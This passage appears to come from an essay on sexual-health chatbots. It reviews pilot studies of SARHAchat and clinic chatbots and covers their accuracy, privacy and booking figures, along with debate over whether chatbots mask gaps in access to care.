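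Health professionals held some of the test conversations, and simulated patients held the rest. The experts judged what the chatbot wrote, so the test can't show whether anyone started a method, kept using it or avoided a pregnancy. In *Feasibility and Acceptability of Sarhachat™*, Brennan, Chen and Baker (2024) tried an early version with 44 people, 32 of whom completed a survey. The chatbot received an "excellent" score of 47% on a standard measure of contraceptive counselling. Users rated it highly for respecting their preferences, but lower for how thoroughly it helped them decide.

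SARHAchat requires no account and doesn't ask for identifying information, so it offers more anonymity than ChatGPT. It isn't completely private, because its developers can still view conversations through an encrypted system. It may also miss the people who would benefit most. UNC notes that more than 19 million American women live in "contraceptive deserts" with few or no services, but the users in the national pilot had heard about the chatbot from their care providers, so they already had someone to ask.

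*Feasibility of using an artificially intelligent chatbot to increase access to information* (Bull, Hood and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot in Colorado that also recorded whether users booked appointments. An SRH chatbot ran at a clinic and a community organisation for nine months and received 1,749 queries from 425 people. One-tenth of those who used the clinic's version then scheduled an appointment. *Chatbots as frontline educators in sexual reproductive health rights* (Uzoma, Chukwuedo and colleagues, 2026) cites this as about 10% of all users, but the figure applies only to the clinic.

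Booking is closer to a health outcome than a satisfaction score is, but the pilot had no comparison group. People who use a clinic's chatbot may already be planning a visit, and some would have booked by phone. The 10% therefore can't serve as p in the model, which covers only people who would otherwise have stayed silent. A booking also doesn't guarantee a visit, and the pilot's main results don't include how many users were diagnosed or treated.

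Other projects have mostly measured what users think. *Mixed-methods, cross-sectional assessment of a client-facing, family planning counseling chatbot* describes a chatbot in Côte d'Ivoire that recommends contraceptive methods and refers people for care. Of 280 users surveyed, 97% agreed that its information was accurate, but they weren't in a good position to check. Most had some university education. Uzoma and colleagues report on a Kenyan chatbot whose users became more confident about discussing contraception, and conclude that controlled trials with health outcomes remain rare.

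Tighter limits can also make a chatbot less useful. Latt and colleagues tested a version called Azure that could use only the Melbourne clinic's information and Australian STI guidelines. It had the highest safety score of the three chatbots in the study, at 97.9% compared with 94.3% for plain ChatGPT. But on general sexual health questions it was correct 69.3% of the time, compared with 82.2% for ChatGPT, partly because it couldn't answer anything outside its documents. People who get no answer may give up or ask ChatGPT instead.

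Most people will probably keep using the chatbot they already have. Its developer could add some of the same features, such as asking about timing, pregnancy and medicines before giving advice, and providing the number and opening hours of a nearby clinic. These changes would help the student with the discharge more than a better chatbot she doesn't know about.

### Whether chatbots distract from the lack of care

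Some critics see reliance on chatbots as a symptom of a failed health system. Barnhart (2026), in *Solidarity or Segregation?*, argues that ChatGPT Health may appear to meet people's needs while leaving the causes in place, because it doesn't make insurance cheaper or add appointments. Wealthier patients may get clinicians who use AI, while others get only the chatbot, and politicians may feel less pressure to pay for clinics. Barnhart wants better access to care, including mobile clinics for rural areas, and chatbots that hand people over to human services. Mobile clinics can reach people with STIs. In South Africa, for example, 11% of the young women with symptoms had received treatment at one.

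Barnhart also expects people without access to care to treat themselves, giving the example of someone asking a chatbot whether antibiotics help with burning during urination. In an American survey that Barnhart cites, 43.6% of 564 people had taken antibiotics without a prescription, for reasons including the cost of seeing a doctor and lack of transport. A woman with gonorrhoea who takes the wrong antibiotic may remain infectious. But the people surveyed had found antibiotics on their own, and Barnhart presents the chatbot's contribution to this risk as plausible but not established.

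People need answers while they wait for a better health system. Heedeok Han, a kidney specialist quoted in Columbia University's *Paging ‘Dr. ChatGPT’*, says patients go online "because providers are inaccessible". Taking away their chatbots wouldn't make doctors easier to reach. A man whose condom broke 58 hours ago has 14 hours left to start medication to prevent HIV, which is too little time for any reform to open a clinic for him.

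The two views are largely compatible, because a chatbot can help someone tonight and still make it easier to neglect clinics over the next ten years. They conflict only if chatbots reduce the pressure to fund care. Chatbots didn't start the shortage, since more than 150 rural American hospitals have closed or stopped inpatient care since 2010, and the closures began well before ChatGPT existed. Poor access can't explain all of chatbots' popularity, because Pew found more use among upper-income adults than lower-income ones. However, about one in five people who had used AI for health told KFF that a major reason was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment.

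Shpiner suggests a compromise: medical practices could run their own chatbots. Patients would ask questions overnight, and staff would review the conversations within a day or so and call anyone who seemed to be in danger. A nurse could then catch a missed ectopic pregnancy or a syphilis sore that the chatbot had dismissed. But patients would have to accept that someone at the practice would read their conversations, so the man with the sore, whose doctor also treats his parents, would probably go back to ChatGPT.
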